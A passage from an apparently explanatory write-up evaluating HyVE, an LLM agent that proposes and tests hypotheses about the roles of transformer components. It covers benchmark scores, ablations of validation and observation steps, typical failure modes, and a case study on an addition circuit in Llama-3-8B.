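
A component description scores 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Two LLM judges grade it and the lower grade counts. These grades agreed well with those of human annotators. Code success is the share of Python calls that ran without an error.

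The tag scores are less impressive when compared with simple guessing rules. Always answering "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. Answering "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head would be right for 104, or 64%. This second rule needs no experiments because each component's name reveals its type. Qwen scores only 3 points above it, and Claude scores 15 points above it.

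Task accuracy is also a weak measure of whether HyVE understood the components, because an LLM can often guess the task from the examples. HyVE's final prompt instructs it to trust the examples if they conflict with its explanations. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code on 31 of the tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. The two agents had identical task accuracy, although Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four. HyVE did better on tags and descriptions.

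Description quality is therefore the most informative of the scores, and none of the models got much above half marks.

### What the experiments added

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without validation, so its first hypothesis went straight to the final steps. Each cell shows the score without validation, then with it.

| | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
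| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 → 0.79 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.24 → 0.25 |

Validation helped Claude and Gemini on every measure. It did little for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, whose code failed most often, perhaps because fewer of their experiments ran.

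However, some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the measurements, because removing validation also removes HyVE's chance to propose a second and third hypothesis. A stricter control would let HyVE revise its hypothesis twice without running any tests.

Removing the observation step instead hurt average performance slightly more on all three measures. By these scores, observing a component's ordinary behavior is about as useful as intervening on it. Khan and colleagues still argue that a correct description needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as a mechanism.

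The choice of LLM mattered much more than either step. Replacing Qwen with Gemini raised description quality by 34 points, while validation raised it by 7 at most. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in their results and the software around it for 1.5%. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs, and a refutation led them to revise a belief in only 26%.

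### Where the loop fails

The first hypothesis is usually reasonable, and most failures came at later stages. Khan and colleagues checked 17 components by hand. For each of the three proprietary models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from the observations, compared with only seven for Qwen.

**Weak validation plans.** HyVE proposed that head 2 in the running-fraction circuit reads the marks at earlier positions and computes the fraction of "x". It planned to replace the head's output with an average value and measure how the answer changed. This test can show that the head matters, but not how it distributes its attention. One of HyVE's descriptions of this head wrongly claimed that it attends more to "x" than to other letters. If the head gave "x" double weight in "c, x, a", the weights would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the answer would be 1/2 instead of 1/3. The planned test could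 not have caught this mistake, but inspecting the attention weights would have.

HyVE failed in a similar way on a spam-detection circuit. Its explanation was that an MLP combined information from earlier words, and its planned test was to disable a neuron and see whether performance dropped. Performance would also drop if the MLP only recognized single words such as "offer". Changing the earlier words while keeping "offer" would have distinguished the two explanations.

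Human annotators rated each plan from 0 to 2 for how directly it tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71, although the annotators agreed with each other much less on these ratings than on the descriptions. Unlike HyVE, the earlier system Popper uses a separate agent to rate each proposed test for relevance, and discards tests below a threshold before running them (*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, 2025).

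**Code errors.** GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52% of its code ran. Common mistakes included mismatching array shapes, misusing the helper functions and forgetting that a start-of-text marker shifts every position by one. If errors were independent, all five attempts would fail only about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵), so the errors probably cluster on harder experiments. A crash is no evidence about the component, but HyVE must still choose between "support" and "refute". Its instructions favor "refute" when the result is unclear, so a bug could count against a correct hypothesis.

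Some components still had no supported hypothesis after three rounds. Qwen left many unresolved, and GPT-5.4 left more than Claude or Gemini. Khan and colleagues found that models with fewer unresolved components tended to give better final explanations. But a hypothesis can gain support because its test was too easy. Claude resolved the most components, though its plans were less sound than those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

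### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

To test HyVE on a naturally trained model, Khan and colleagues used a circuit that Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) described in *All for One*. When Llama-3-8B adds three numbers, A + B + C, the tokens don't need to exchange information for roughly the first half of the layers. Layers 15 and 16 then carry the numbers to the last token, where the remaining layers work out the sum. When Mamidanna and colleagues restricted the model to this route, it kept 99.5% of its correct answers.

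Their study did not give roles for individual components, so Khan and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that study, chose ten components and worked out their roles through interventions on 99 sums. The model got all 99 right before any intervention.

| Component | Reference role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries A | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Carries B | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Carries C | 75% |
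| Head 15.31 | Backup for C | 98% |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for C | No drop |
| Layer 20 MLP | Builds features used in the sum | 74% |
| Layer 29 MLP | Redundant | 100% |
| Layer 31 MLP | Redundant | 99% |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | Redundant | 100% |

The four redundant components are deliberately misleading test cases. Under the logit lens, their outputs point towards the correct answer, but the model performs almost as well without them.

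Using Claude, HyVE first proposed that head 16.1 was the main carrier of C, because the head attended mostly to C. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, so HyVE rejected the claim. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and removed it together with heads 15.3 and 15.31. Accuracy fell further than when only those two heads were removed, which supported the new claim. A method that relied only on the attention pattern would probably have kept the first, wrong explanation.

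Three people rated the final descriptions. The fourth column below counts each partly correct description as half correct, so the results can be roughly compared with description quality on the compiled circuits.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Llama score | Compiled circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

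Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the compiled circuits but by far the worst of the Llama circuit. Ten components are too few to separate Claude from GPT-5.4, but Gemini's drop is too large to attribute to chance. Gemini often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component mattered. The compiled circuits don't test for this mistake, because every component that HyVE has to explain there contributes to the answer. HyVE's standard prompt may have made this mistake more likely on Llama, since it describes all the listed components as causally relevant.

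Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on such tiny models won't work on large ones. But Claude and GPT-5.4 scored higher on Llama than on the tiny models. The scores come from different judges, but the Llama roles may also be easier to describe. "Carries B to the last token" is almost visible in an attention pattern, while a step in an arbitrary program may have no familiar name. So a high or low score on the compiled circuits is a poor guide to how a model will score on a natural one.

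More compiled circuits would be hard to make and would help less than different ones. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training procedure to 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting transformers failed to reproduce their program's behavior. Many of the existing models have spare attention heads that training kept out of the calculation, but the benchmark includes none of these heads. Adding some of them to the list would test whether HyVE can recognize a component that does nothing for the task.
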